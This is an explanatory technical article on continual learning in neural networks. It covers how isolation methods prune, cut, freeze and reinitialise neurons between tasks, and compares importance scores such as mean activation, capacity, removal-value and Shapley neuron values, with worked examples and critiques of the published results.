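# Continual learning by pruning, freeing and reinitialising neurons

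## What the method does and what it is for

Continual learning is the training of one neural network on a sequence of tasks, where the data for each task is gone by the time the next one begins. With ordinary training, the network learns each new task but forgets the old ones. One remedy is to confine each task to the neurons it needs. After training on a task, an algorithm finds the neurons that the task hardly uses, disconnects them from the ones it does use, gives them new random weights and trains them on the next task. The network stays the same size, needs no stored data from old tasks, and keeps the same answers to those tasks during later training, but it eventually runs out of unused neurons.

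### Networks, tasks and forgetting

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the layer below by a number, the weight of that connection, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The usual function in this line of work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Neuron $j$ therefore outputs

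$$h_j=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i+b_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ in the layer below, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias. Some ReLU neurons end training with a negative sum for every input in the data. They always output zero, so deleting them costs nothing on that data.

Training adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time, in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The last layer, called the head, has one output per possible answer. In convolutional networks, which mostly process images, filters (or channels) are the counterpart of neurons, and the method treats them the same way. A task is one stage of training with its own data, such as a set of bird photographs with species labels.

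*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment that first drew attention to forgetting in neural networks. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 additions from 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9 until it got all of them right, then trained it on the corresponding 17 additions with a two. Within five learning trials, accuracy on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the ones right. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget some of the first list, but they do so gradually, which is why the network's abrupt loss is called catastrophic forgetting.

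Forgetting happens because all tasks share one set of weights. Training on the twos moves each weight to suit the twos, without regard for the ones. Researchers in the 1980s expected some forgetting, but Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small updates would mostly cancel out in their effect on old knowledge. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts this guess and its failure. It also notes that the same network learns both tasks if training mixes their examples. Everything below depends on this fact, because it shows that the network has enough room for both tasks and that sequential training overwrites the first with the second.

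### Stability against plasticity

The crudest way to prevent forgetting is to stop changing the weights after the first task, but the model then can't learn anything new. Stability is the ability to preserve old knowledge, and plasticity is the ability to take in new knowledge. *FIRE* (2026) summarises the field by saying that strong stability can make a model rigid, while too much plasticity makes it forget what it learned before.

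Most continual learning methods fall into a few families, according to how they balance learning new tasks with remembering old ones. Regularisation methods, such as elastic weight consolidation, penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, which slows forgetting but does not rule it out. Replay methods mix stored or generated examples of old tasks into the new training data. They work well in many settings, but they need memory and raise privacy problems when the data is sensitive. Growing methods add new neurons for each task, so the model gets bigger with every task.

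Pruning and reusing neurons is an isolation method, meaning it reserves different parameters for different tasks. In *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025) cite an older list of remedies by Richardson and Thomas. The list's only remedy for a network of fixed size that cannot revisit old data is to keep the representations of different tasks from overlapping. Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar (2026) point out in *SPARS* that isolation progressively uses up the network. A long enough sequence of tasks will fill it.

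### How to tell whether a network has forgotten

Average accuracy over all tasks is the obvious score, and it hides the very thing at issue. A network with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with 100% on the first and 0% on the second, though one has forgotten everything and the other has learned nothing new. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, therefore test the network on every task after each stage of training. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, with $T$ tasks in all. Then

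$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_{T,i}\qquad\qquad \text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\big)$$

ACC is the average accuracy across all tasks at the end of the sequence. BWT, or backward transfer, is the average change in accuracy on each earlier task from just after the network learned it to the end of the sequence. Suppose a network scores 95%, 92% and 90% on three tasks just after learning each one, and by the end the first has fallen to 60% and the second to 80%. ACC is (60 + 80 + 90)/3, or about 77%. BWT is (−35 − 12)/2 = −23.5 percentage points, which is severe forgetting. Forward transfer is how much earlier tasks help with a new one.

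A method that never alters an old task's part of the network has a backward transfer (BWT) of exactly zero. A network that learns its first task and then nothing else also scores zero, so BWT has to be reported together with accuracy on the new tasks. Pruning task $i$ can itself reduce accuracy, and BWT includes that loss only if $R_{i,i}$, the accuracy on task $i$ just after learning it, is recorded before pruning.

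Scores also depend on the information available to the system at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs and later learns to tell cows from horses. In task-incremental testing, the system receives both the image and the pair it belongs to, so it can use a separate head for each task and never has to compare a cat with a cow. In class-incremental testing, it receives only the image and must choose among all four animals. The paper also reports results for a network trained on the ten handwritten digits two at a time, with no protection against forgetting. Its final score was 84% in task-incremental testing and 20% in class-incremental testing, which is the score of a network that gets only the last two digits right.

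Isolation suits task-incremental testing because the system can look up which neurons and which head go with the task. But in this setting, training a small separate network for each task also avoids all forgetting. Most of the methods that van de Ven and his co-authors tested did worse than this baseline when the total number of parameters was held equal. A scheme for reusing neurons has to beat it to be worth using, which it can do by letting new tasks build on features learned for old tasks and by giving each task only as many neurons as it turns out to need. Class-incremental testing is harder for isolation, because protecting the neurons that separate cats from dogs does not teach the network to separate cats from cows.

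### Why there are neurons to spare

The method needs a trained network to have neurons it can do without. Usually it does, because people build networks much larger than a single task requires. *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning* (Golkar, Kagan and Cho, 2019), whose method the rest of this account mostly follows, cites a compression of VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, by more than 16 times, with over 90% of its connections unused. VGG-16 is a favourable example, though, because it has some 140 million parameters. Later designs do similar work with far fewer, so they may have less spare capacity.

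Pruning removes parts of a network that contribute little, either single weights or whole neurons. To see the difference, suppose two successive hidden layers, A and B, have ten neurons each. Every neuron in A feeds every neuron in B, so 10 × 10 = 100 weights join the layers.

If a pruning algorithm deletes the 84 smallest of these weights individually, the 16 survivors will probably be scattered across the grid, and most of the twenty neurons will still have some part in the task. If it instead removes whole neurons, keeping four in A and four in B, 16 weights (4 × 4) also survive, but they form a compact block, which is a narrower network inside the original one, and the other twelve neurons have no part in the task.

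Whether a method prunes single weights or whole neurons matters when the network learns a second task. If task 1 used only some of the weights into a neuron, task 2 will use the others, and the neuron's output will change. The system then has to store a mask, a record of which weights belong to which task, and apply the right one each time it runs. If the whole neuron is reserved for task 1, its output stays the same whatever task 2 changes elsewhere, and one pass through the network can serve every task. The drawback of removing only whole neurons is that a neuron with two useful incoming weights out of ten has to be kept with all ten.

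### The loop

Here is the whole procedure on layers A and B, in the order in which it runs.

1. **Train on task 1 with a sparsity penalty.** The training objective becomes $L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum|w|$, the ordinary error plus a charge on the size of every weight. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how heavy the charge is. Weights that do not earn their keep shrink towards zero, and many neurons go quiet.
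2. **Score the neurons.** Each neuron gets an importance score, an estimate of how much the task depends on it. Golkar and his co-authors use its average activation over the task's data.
3. **Prune.** Neurons that score below a threshold become free, and the rest become active. Raising the threshold frees more neurons but eventually hurts task 1. Accepting a small, controlled loss at this point, to leave room for later tasks, goes by the name of graceful forgetting. In the example, four neurons in each layer stay active and six become free. The active neurons and the weights between them are task 1's sub-network.
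4. **Cut.** Each weight that leads from a free neuron in A into an active neuron in B goes to zero for good. There are 6 × 4 = 24 of them.
5. **Freeze.** The 16 weights from active to active neurons keep their values from now on, as do the biases of the active neurons.
6. **Reinitialise.** The remaining 60 weights all lead into free neurons in B, and they get fresh random values. Of these, 24 are reuse connections, which come from active neurons in A and let the next task read features that task 1 learned. The other 36 come from free neurons.
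7. **Train on task 2**, updating only those 60 weights, and usually with a new head. Then go back to step 2. Whichever free neurons task 2 turns out to need join the active set, and the cutting and freezing start again with a smaller pool.

Steps 4 and 5 prevent different problems, which *Continual Learning with Node-Importance based Adaptive Group Sparse Regularization* (Jung, Ahn and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes. Without freezing, training on task 2 changes the weights into an active neuron, and the neuron stops computing what task 1 relied on. Freezing alone keeps those weights fixed, but a free neuron in A can still feed an active neuron in B. Once task 2 has retrained the free neuron, the active one receives a different input and gives a different output. Cutting the connection between them prevents this interference, which Jung and colleagues call negative transfer.

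Because step 7 adds a new head, the network grows slightly with each task. Golkar and his co-authors also describe a version with one shared head, in which each task uses only the neurons in the last hidden layer that were trained on that task. This keeps the network's size constant, but new tasks cannot reuse anything in that layer. When a network with separate heads runs out of free neurons, a new head can still be trained on top of the frozen features. In the shared-head version, the network cannot learn any new tasks once the last hidden layer is full.

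### Where the idea comes from

The idea that forgetting comes from overlap appeared soon after forgetting itself was discovered. *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) measures the overlap of two inputs by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden neuron and averaging over the layer. For example, activations of (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. Two inputs that activate entirely different neurons have an overlap of zero, so learning one cannot interfere with the other.

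French's remedy, activation sharpening, slightly raises the activation of the most active hidden neurons and lowers that of the others at each training step, so that each input comes to rely on a few neurons. It sharply cut the time a tiny network needed to relearn old material. However, French expected sharpened networks to lose some of their ability to generalise. In the extreme case, a look-up table has no overlap and never forgets, but it cannot generalise to anything it has not stored. The same trade-off arises in pruning methods when choosing how much a new task may share with old ones.

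*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) enforced the separation that sharpening only encouraged, and did so on modern image classifiers. After each task, it pruned the smallest weights, fixed the remaining ones and trained the freed weights on the next task. Mallya and Lazebnik also tried a neuron-level version, which removed whole filters and zeroed the connections from freed filters into kept ones. They thought this version was worse, mainly because they could not free enough filters without hurting performance on the original task.

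Two years later, Golkar, Kagan and Cho based their method, Continual Learning via Neural Pruning (CLNP), on whole neurons. In the workshop version they credit the life cycle of biological neurons as inspiration and describe the cut connections as "permanently severed". Pruning whole neurons probably worked better for them partly because their sparsity penalty empties neurons during training, whereas Mallya and Lazebnik started from a network that had not been trained to be sparse. Golkar, Kagan and Cho's image tasks were also much smaller, which leaves more of a network idle. In 2020, Jung and his co-authors kept the same loop but changed the penalty to act on all of a neuron's incoming weights together. Training then sets unneeded neurons to exactly zero, so no separate search for a threshold is needed.

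## Scoring how much each neuron matters to a task

Once a network has learned a task, the algorithm scores how important each neuron is to that task. It has to do this straight away, because the task's data will soon be gone. If a neuron that the task needs scores too low, the algorithm frees it and the task loses accuracy, while keeping a useless neuron that scores too high leaves one fewer for later tasks. Depending on the method, scoring takes anything from a single pass over the data to thousands of test runs of the network.

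### Mean activation

The simplest score is the neuron's average output over the task's data:

$$a_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}h_j(x_m)$$

where $h_j(x_m)$ is the output of neuron $j$ on the $m$-th of $n$ examples. Golkar and colleagues keep every neuron whose average exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, they free only the ReLU neurons that never produce anything on the task's data. A higher threshold also frees neurons that are merely quiet, on the assumption that a quiet neuron does little. The computation needs one forward pass, with no gradients and no extra training.

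The formula suits ReLU, whose outputs are never negative. With an activation function that can be negative, a highly active neuron's positive and negative outputs could cancel, leaving an average near zero. Golkar and colleagues' pseudocode averages absolute values, which would avoid this problem, but they tested only ReLU networks.

Jung and colleagues carry the score from task to task. After task $t$ they update

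$$\Omega_j^{t}=0.9\,\Omega_j^{t-1}+a_j^{t}$$

They call this exponential averaging, but the new term isn't multiplied by 0.1, so the score is a sum in which old terms fade. The score of a neuron with a mean activation of 1 on every task climbs from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and approaches 10. One with a mean activation of 1 on the first task and 0 on the next nine ends with a score of 0.39. Its score never reaches zero, so the neuron never counts as free again. But the score also sets how firmly training holds a neuron's weights in place, so neurons that only an early task needs lose protection as tasks accumulate.

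Neurons from earlier tasks can also score too high. A neuron from task 1 keeps firing on the images of task 2, which raises its $\Omega$ even if nothing trained on task 2 uses its output. The score's main advantage is that it takes little memory, because it is one number per neuron. When Jung and colleagues trained AlexNet (a large image classifier) on bird photographs, their importance scores took over 10,000 times less memory than those of methods that store one per weight.

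### How well mean activation predicts importance

Jung and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which they split into ten tasks. They removed neurons in three orders: highest score first, lowest score first and random. Predictions got worse much faster when they removed the highest-scoring neurons first, both after the first task and after all ten. Gurbuz and Dovrolis (2022) found the same on handwritten digits with *NISPA*, a continual learning method for sparse networks. Their test network had 10% of its possible connections, and removing its most active neurons hurt performance far more than removing others.

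Gurbuz and Dovrolis also found that most neurons in a layer had an average output close to zero, while a few had a large one. This happens because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero. The distribution was already very lopsided after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and stayed that way. This is useful for continual learning because a few neurons account for most of a layer's activity, and the rest may be available for other tasks.

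These experiments support the score less than they seem to. They show that the most active neurons matter, but pruning relies on the least active ones being unimportant. Jung and colleagues did remove the least active neurons first, but they emphasise the gap between the highest-first curve and the other two, which is little evidence that the least active neurons are safer to remove than random ones. Golkar and colleagues guard more directly against removing important neurons by checking accuracy on held-out data when they set the threshold. Neither removal test compared mean activation with another score. Jung and colleagues left that to future work and kept mean activation for its simplicity.

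### When mean activation misleads

Mean activation doesn't account for a neuron's outgoing weights. A neuron with low activation and large outgoing weights can affect the next layer more than a highly active neuron with tiny ones.

Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's output, because $\max(0, z/10)$ is a tenth of $\max(0, z)$. But it makes the neuron's mean activation ten times smaller, so a fixed threshold on mean activation could keep the neuron in one version of the network and free it in the other.

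The sparsity penalty used in training reduces this problem. Among all the equivalent scalings of a neuron, $\sum|w|$ is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have the same total absolute size, so the penalty pushes every neuron towards that scaling. But the effect is weak when the penalty is small, and Golkar and colleagues set the penalty separately for each layer, which changes the scaling it favours.

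Average activation is also a poor score for two other kinds of neuron. A neuron that fires strongly but rarely, for instance on a single unusual class, has a low average because it is silent on everything else. A neuron with a constant high output has a high average even though it carries no information about the input.

### Capacity

Mobahi and Bartlett (2026), in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*, fix the scaling problem by scoring what a neuron sends to the next layer. HOPE is a framework for compressing trained networks. A neuron with output $h_j$ and outgoing weights $\mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}_j$ adds the vector $h_j\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}_j$ to the inputs of the layer above. The neuron's capacity is the root-mean-square length of that vector:

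$$c_j=\|\mathbf{w}^{\text{out}}_j\|\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[h_j^2\big]}$$

"Capacity" here does not mean the room a network has left for later tasks. Dividing the incoming weights by ten and multiplying the outgoing ones by ten leaves $c_j$ unchanged, because the two factors cancel. Squaring the outputs before averaging also gives a higher score to a neuron that fires rarely but strongly.

The two scores can disagree completely, as they do for these four invented neurons:

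| Neuron | Output on the task's data | Norm of outgoing weights | Mean activation | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 2 on half the examples, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Constant | 0.3 on every example | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Quiet | 0.2 on half the examples, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| Rare | 5 on one example in 100, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If only two neurons can be kept, scoring by mean activation keeps the strongly active neuron and the constant one, while scoring by capacity keeps the weakly active neuron and the rarely active one.

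Capacity costs about as much as mean activation: one forward pass to collect the squared outputs, plus the norms of weights that are already in memory. Networks with batch normalisation don't even need the pass. Batch normalisation is a common step that standardises the sum going into each neuron, then multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. Mobahi and Bartlett assume that the result follows a bell curve with mean $\beta$ and standard deviation $|\gamma|$, which gives for ReLU

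$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_j^2\big]=(\gamma^2+\beta^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\gamma|}\right)+\beta|\gamma|\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\gamma|}\right)$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$ the mean square is 0.5, since ReLU discards half of a symmetrical signal. With $\beta=-2$ it is about 0.006, because the sum is almost always negative and the neuron is nearly dead. The bell-curve assumption relies on each neuron adding up many inputs, so it is shakier in a network that a sparsity penalty has left with few working connections.

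Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, instead computes capacity from a sample of real data. Aguilar notes that capacity's main limit is that it measures the size of a neuron's contribution, and a large contribution doesn't necessarily help the task. The constant neuron in the table has a capacity of 0.30, although a fixed bias in the next layer could replace it. A neuron's large outgoing weights can also all lead to neurons that the algorithm is about to free. The obvious fix for this is to score the layers from the top down and count only the outgoing weights that lead to neurons already marked for keeping.

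### Removal-value

Capacities in different layers are hard to compare, because some layers simply work with bigger numbers than others. Mobahi and Bartlett therefore define the cost of removing a neuron relative to the rest of its layer. They require the cost to stay the same if every capacity in the layer doubles, and to grow without limit as the layer empties, so that compression never deletes a whole layer by accident. Aguilar uses the same formula as an importance score and calls it the removal-value:

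$$\Phi_j=\frac{N\,c_j}{E-c_j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer and $E$ is the sum of their capacities. (This $\Phi_j$ is unrelated to the normal distribution above.) The denominator is the capacity left after the removal. The factor $N$ keeps neurons in wide layers from scoring low merely because they have many neighbours, and it puts the removal-value of an average neuron close to 1 in any wide layer.

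For a layer with capacities 4, 3, 2 and 1, $N$ is 4 and $E$ is 10:

| Capacity | Removal-value | Average over removal orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16/6 = 2.67 | 3.56 |
| 3 | 12/7 = 1.71 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 0.56 |

The right-hand column gives the quantity that Aguilar's formula approximates. To calculate it, the neurons are removed one at a time in every possible order, and each neuron's cost at the point of its removal is averaged over those orders. The average leaves out orders in which the neuron goes last, because no neurons would remain and the cost would be infinite. Aguilar proves that the formula never exceeds this average. In a layer of four neurons, the formula gives much lower values but the same ranking.

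Removal-value always ranks the neurons within a layer in the same order as capacity, but it is useful for setting a single cut-off across layers. Suppose another layer has capacities of 40, 30, 20 and 10. A cut-off of 5 on capacity would free the whole of the first layer and keep the whole of the second. A cut-off on removal-value would prune both layers alike, because their removal-values are identical. Aguilar tested removal-value in an image classifier after cutting the connections from trainable neurons into frozen ones. Choosing the frozen neurons by removal-value preserved about five percentage points more old-task accuracy than Mobahi and Bartlett's own selection rule. Aguilar did not try mean activation as an alternative.

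### Shapley neuron values

The scores so far estimate importance from activations and weights. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) instead measures each neuron's effect on performance. Its method, SNV, treats neurons as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the network's accuracy. Each neuron's score is its Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint payoff fairly. In a convolutional network, the players are whole filters.

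Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of all $N$ neurons and $V(S)$ the accuracy when only the neurons in $S$ work normally. The value of neuron $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal{M}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the accuracy that neuron $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the neurons in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average gain in accuracy from switching on neuron $i$, over all orders of switching on the neurons one at a time.

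Consider a toy network of three neurons with an accuracy of 50% when all are off. P and Q do the same job, so that either one adds 30 points and the second adds nothing. R does a different job and always adds 10. P comes before Q in half of all orderings, so its value is 15, and so is Q's. R's value is 10. The values add up to 40 points, the difference between the full network's 90% and the starting 50%. (Vahedifar and colleagues state that the values add up to the full network's performance, which is true only if the switched-off network scores zero.)

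Testing neurons by removing one at a time fails for duplicates like these. Removing only P or only Q does no harm, so an algorithm might free both and lose 30 points. Shapley values avoid that mistake, but the neurons with the highest values are not always the best group to keep. If there is room for only two neurons, the two highest values belong to P and Q, which give 80% together, while P and R would give 90%. Rankings by mean activation or capacity have the same problem. Mobahi and Bartlett's framework handles redundancy separately, by merging pairs of similar neurons into one.

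Vahedifar and colleagues switch a filter off by replacing its output with its average over validation images, without retraining the network afterwards. A filter with a constant output therefore gets a value of exactly zero, which is right because it carries no information. But the loop in the previous section sets a freed neuron's connections to zero, which would also remove the constant's contribution to the neurons it feeds into. To free such a neuron safely, the algorithm would have to add that contribution to those neurons' biases.

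### What Shapley values cost

Computing the values exactly is impractical because, with 100 neurons, each value involves $2^{99}$ groups. When Vahedifar and colleagues tried it on a small digit benchmark, the calculation was 30% complete after a week on four graphics processors. SNV therefore uses three shortcuts to approximate the values.

The basic method estimates each neuron's importance by sampling. It shuffles the neurons into a random order, switches them on one by one, and records how much each one changes the accuracy. It repeats this with new random orders, then averages the changes recorded for each neuron.

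Truncation skips the early part of each order, when so few neurons are on that the network barely works. The algorithm records nothing until performance passes a small threshold. This saves many test runs, but the estimate then covers only a neuron's contributions to a network that already works to some degree.

The last shortcut borrows a stopping rule from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machines without wasting pulls on the poor ones. SNV only has to find the $k$ neurons with the highest values, so it tracks a margin of error for each estimate and stops sampling a neuron once it is clearly above or below the cut-off. If the $k$-th highest estimate is 0.010, sampling stops for a neuron at 0.030 ± 0.005 but continues for one at 0.012 ± 0.004. The process ends when every neuron is clearly on one side of the cut-off. The number of neurons to keep,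 $k$, has to be fixed beforehand.

Vahedifar and colleagues timed the shortcuts on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with class-incremental testing. Training on one task took 5 minutes.

| Version | Scoring time per task | Whole run | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 5.2 min | 97 min | 54.92% |
| With truncation | 2.6 min | 73 min | 54.84% |
| With truncation and bandit stopping | 1.3 min | 62 min | 54.70% |

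The paper describes the saving from truncation as often close to tenfold, but here it was twofold. Even with every shortcut, scoring added about a quarter to the training time of each task, and more than a third on Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images (4.2 minutes on top of 11.8). The paper names this added time as the method's main practical limitation, since it grows with the width of the network. Scoring by mean activation or capacity takes one pass over the data at any width.

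### The comparison with Winning SubNetworks

The strongest evidence for SNV's scores is a comparison with Winning SubNetworks, a 2022 method that gives each task a mask over individual weights. Vahedifar and colleagues gave both methods the same budget, as a percentage of the network per task, and used task-incremental testing. These are the average accuracies after ten CIFAR-100 tasks:

| Budget per task | SNV | Winning SubNetworks | Gap in points |
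|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 71.74% | 59.65% | 12.09 |
| 5% | 74.52% | 60.19% | 14.33 |
| 10% | 76.19% | 61.22% | 14.97 |
| 30% | 77.89% | 63.15% | 14.74 |
| 50% | 79.76% | 64.00% | 15.76 |

The gap is large, and SNV also led by 9 to 14 points at every budget on Tiny-ImageNet. Neither method forgot anything, so the difference comes entirely from how well each task was learned. Vahedifar and colleagues conclude that the comparison isolates the effect of choosing neurons by Shapley value.

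SNV's lead over Winning SubNetworks can't be credited to its score alone, because the two methods differ in other ways. SNV selects filters and Winning SubNetworks selects weights, so keeping the same percentage leaves them with different numbers of weights. If a task keeps half the filters in each of two successive layers, only a quarter of the weights between those layers join kept filters. SNV therefore probably used fewer working weights per task, which makes its lead more impressive. But choosing whole filters has an advantage under any filter score, because the next task gets complete filters to train, whereas choosing scattered weights leaves it with filters that are partly fixed and partly free. Vahedifar and colleagues also tuned more settings for SNV than for Winning SubNetworks, for which they searched only over the learning rate.

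The pattern of the gaps doesn't fit their explanation well, either. A good ranking should matter most when the budget allows very few neurons. Vahedifar and colleagues say the gap widens as the budget shrinks, but in their figures it is smallest at 3% and largest at 50%, on both datasets.

NISPA also selects whole units, and it scores them by activation. In the same comparison it reached 62.35% on CIFAR-100, which is within the range of Winning SubNetworks' results (59.65% to 64.00%) and far below SNV's at every budget, so choosing whole filters can't be enough by itself. NISPA also uses a sparse network and rewires its connections during training, and it lost 3.48 points on earlier tasks in this test, so its result is weak evidence about activation as a score.

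A fair test would run SNV's own procedure at the same budgets, with the filters chosen by mean activation, by capacity and at random. Vahedifar and colleagues report no such test. Their timing experiment offers a small hint of the result. The shortcuts raised the standard deviation of the scores between runs from 0.008 to 0.018, but accuracy fell by only 0.22 points. If the exact ranking matters that little, a cruder score that needs only a single forward pass might come close to SNV.

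## Choosing how many neurons a task keeps

An importance score ranks the neurons, but the number kept depends on two settings, the sparsity penalty during training and the cut-off applied afterwards. Golkar and colleagues use both, while Jung and colleagues use only the penalty and Gurbuz and Dovrolis only the cut-off.

### Penalising weights or whole neurons

Golkar and colleagues penalise the absolute size of every weight (an L1 penalty). This penalty pulls on small weights as hard as on large ones, and its strength can differ from layer to layer. On permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of the same handwritten digits in a different way, they set the coefficient to $10^{-7}$ in the first layer, $10^{-5}$ in the second and $10^{-6}$ in the last.

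An L1 penalty acts on each weight separately, but the method has to keep or free whole neurons. Tousside, Mohr and Frochte (2026), in *Group and Exclusive Sparse Regularization-based Continual Learning of CNNs*, point out that the penalty tends to remove scattered weights but leave their filters in place, which usually lowers accuracy in deep convolutional networks. Golkar et al. therefore also need an activation threshold.

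A group penalty charges for all the weights into a neuron together. Jung and colleagues add this term to the training objective:

$$\mu\sum_{j\ \text{free}}\|\mathbf{w}_j\|$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the list of weights into neuron $j$, and $\|\mathbf{w}_j\|$ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The penalty's sum covers only the free neurons, and a different penalty holds the active ones near their old values. The idea comes from work on single tasks. *Learning the Number of Neurons in Deep Networks* (Alvarez and Salzmann, 2016) used a group penalty to set the width of each layer during training instead of beforehand.

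### The proximal step

Ordinary gradient descent rarely brings a neuron's weights to exactly zero, even with a group penalty. Near zero, the penalty's pull stays just as strong, so a step tends to overshoot. Jung and his co-authors therefore apply the penalty separately, in what is known as a proximal step. Suppose ordinary training has moved the weights into a neuron to $\mathbf{v}$. The proximal step replaces $\mathbf{v}$ with the $\mathbf{w}$ that minimises

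$$\mu\|\mathbf{w}\|+\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{v}\|^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first part favours short vectors, and the second favours vectors close to $\mathbf{v}$. Among all vectors of a given length $r$, the closest to $\mathbf{v}$ is the one that points the same way, so the only thing left to find is $r$. The expression becomes

$$\mu r+\frac{(r-\|\mathbf{v}\|)^2}{2\eta}$$

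Its slope is zero at $r=\|\mathbf{v}\|-\eta\mu$. If that number is negative, the expression only grows as $r$ rises from zero, so the best length is zero. The result is

$$\mathbf{w}=\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\eta\mu}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}\Big)\,\mathbf{v}$$

So each step shortens the vector by $\eta\mu$, and any neuron whose vector is shorter than that goes to exactly zero.

On CIFAR-100, Jung and his co-authors used a learning rate of 0.001 and a penalty of 10, which makes $\eta\mu$ equal to 0.01. A neuron with incoming weights of 0.03 and 0.04 has a length of 0.05. The step shortens it to 0.04, leaving weights of 0.024 and 0.032. If a neuron has a length of 0.008, the step sets all its incoming weights to zero.

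In a neuron with weights of 0.5 and 0.005, a group penalty step shrinks both weights by 2%, to 0.49 and 0.0049, so the neuron keeps both connections. An L1 step of the same size instead subtracts up to 0.01 from each weight, leaving 0.49 and zero, so the neuron stays active but loses a connection.

Jung and colleagues apply the step once per epoch. At a constant learning rate, 100 epochs can take at most 1.0 off a neuron's length, so a neuron that training keeps strengthening easily survives. They also cut the learning rate to a third whenever the validation loss does not improve for five epochs. That shrinks $\eta\mu$ too, so most pruning probably happens early in training. Once a neuron's incoming weights are zero, it typically gets no gradient and stays off for the rest of the task. When training ends, every neuron with a score of exactly zero is free.

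The method worked better when the scores of unimportant neurons were exactly zero. In one test, Jung and his co-authors dropped the proximal step and let an ordinary optimiser handle the penalty, so they had to count scores below $10^{-4}$ as zero. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was much lower, and the number of free neurons fell faster, because the unimportant neurons still had small weights and kept learning in every task. The paper gives results for only one threshold, so a better one might have closed some of the gap.

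Tousside and colleagues lose this exactness by replacing the proximal step with an approximation that always subtracts the full amount, even from filters shorter than that amount. They combine the group penalty with a penalty on the square of each filter's total absolute weight, which is meant to make filters learn different features. The group penalty dominates in the lower layers, where classes can share features, and the other penalty dominates near the output. In the bottom layer, where only the group penalty applies, the approximation would turn a filter of length 0.008 into one of length 0.002 pointing in the opposite direction. If training didn't change the filter in between, the next step would return it to 0.008.

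Even so, removing the combined penalty lowered average accuracy from 74.5% to 69.1% on CIFAR-10 followed by ten tasks from CIFAR-100, and from 77.1% to 73.6% on 25 two-class tasks from ImageNet. The comparison was with no penalty at all, so it doesn't show whether the combined penalty beats L1.

### Graceful forgetting

Graceful forgetting sets the acceptable loss in advance and frees as many neurons as that loss allows. (Ling and Bohn (2019), in *A Conceptual Framework for Lifelong Learning*, use the term more widely, for giving up unimportant tasks to make room.) Golkar and colleagues proceed as follows for each task:

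1. Set aside part of the task's data for validation.
2. Train the network several times, with different penalties and learning rates, and note the best validation accuracy.
3. Keep every trained version within $m$% of that best accuracy.
4. For each of these, raise the activation threshold as far as possible without leaving the margin.
5. Choose the version with the most free neurons.

Here is an invented example with a margin of 1%. The best validation accuracy is 90%, so the floor is 89%.

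| Penalty | Validation accuracy before pruning | Neurons free at the highest allowed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 89.6% | 20% |
| Weak | 90.0% | 35% |
| Medium | 89.4% | 60% |
| Strong | 87.5% | outside the margin |

The procedure picks the medium penalty, although the weak one gave a more accurate network. Pruning can lower the weak-penalty network's accuracy by a full point and the medium-penalty network's by only 0.4 points, but training has already made so many of the medium-penalty network's neurons inactive that it can be pruned with less loss of accuracy.

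Steps 3 to 5 need only test runs on the validation data, not training. Anyone who tunes a network already does step 2, so the procedure adds little computation. The accuracy loss happens only once per task, because the later steps of the loop keep the pruned sub-network fixed.

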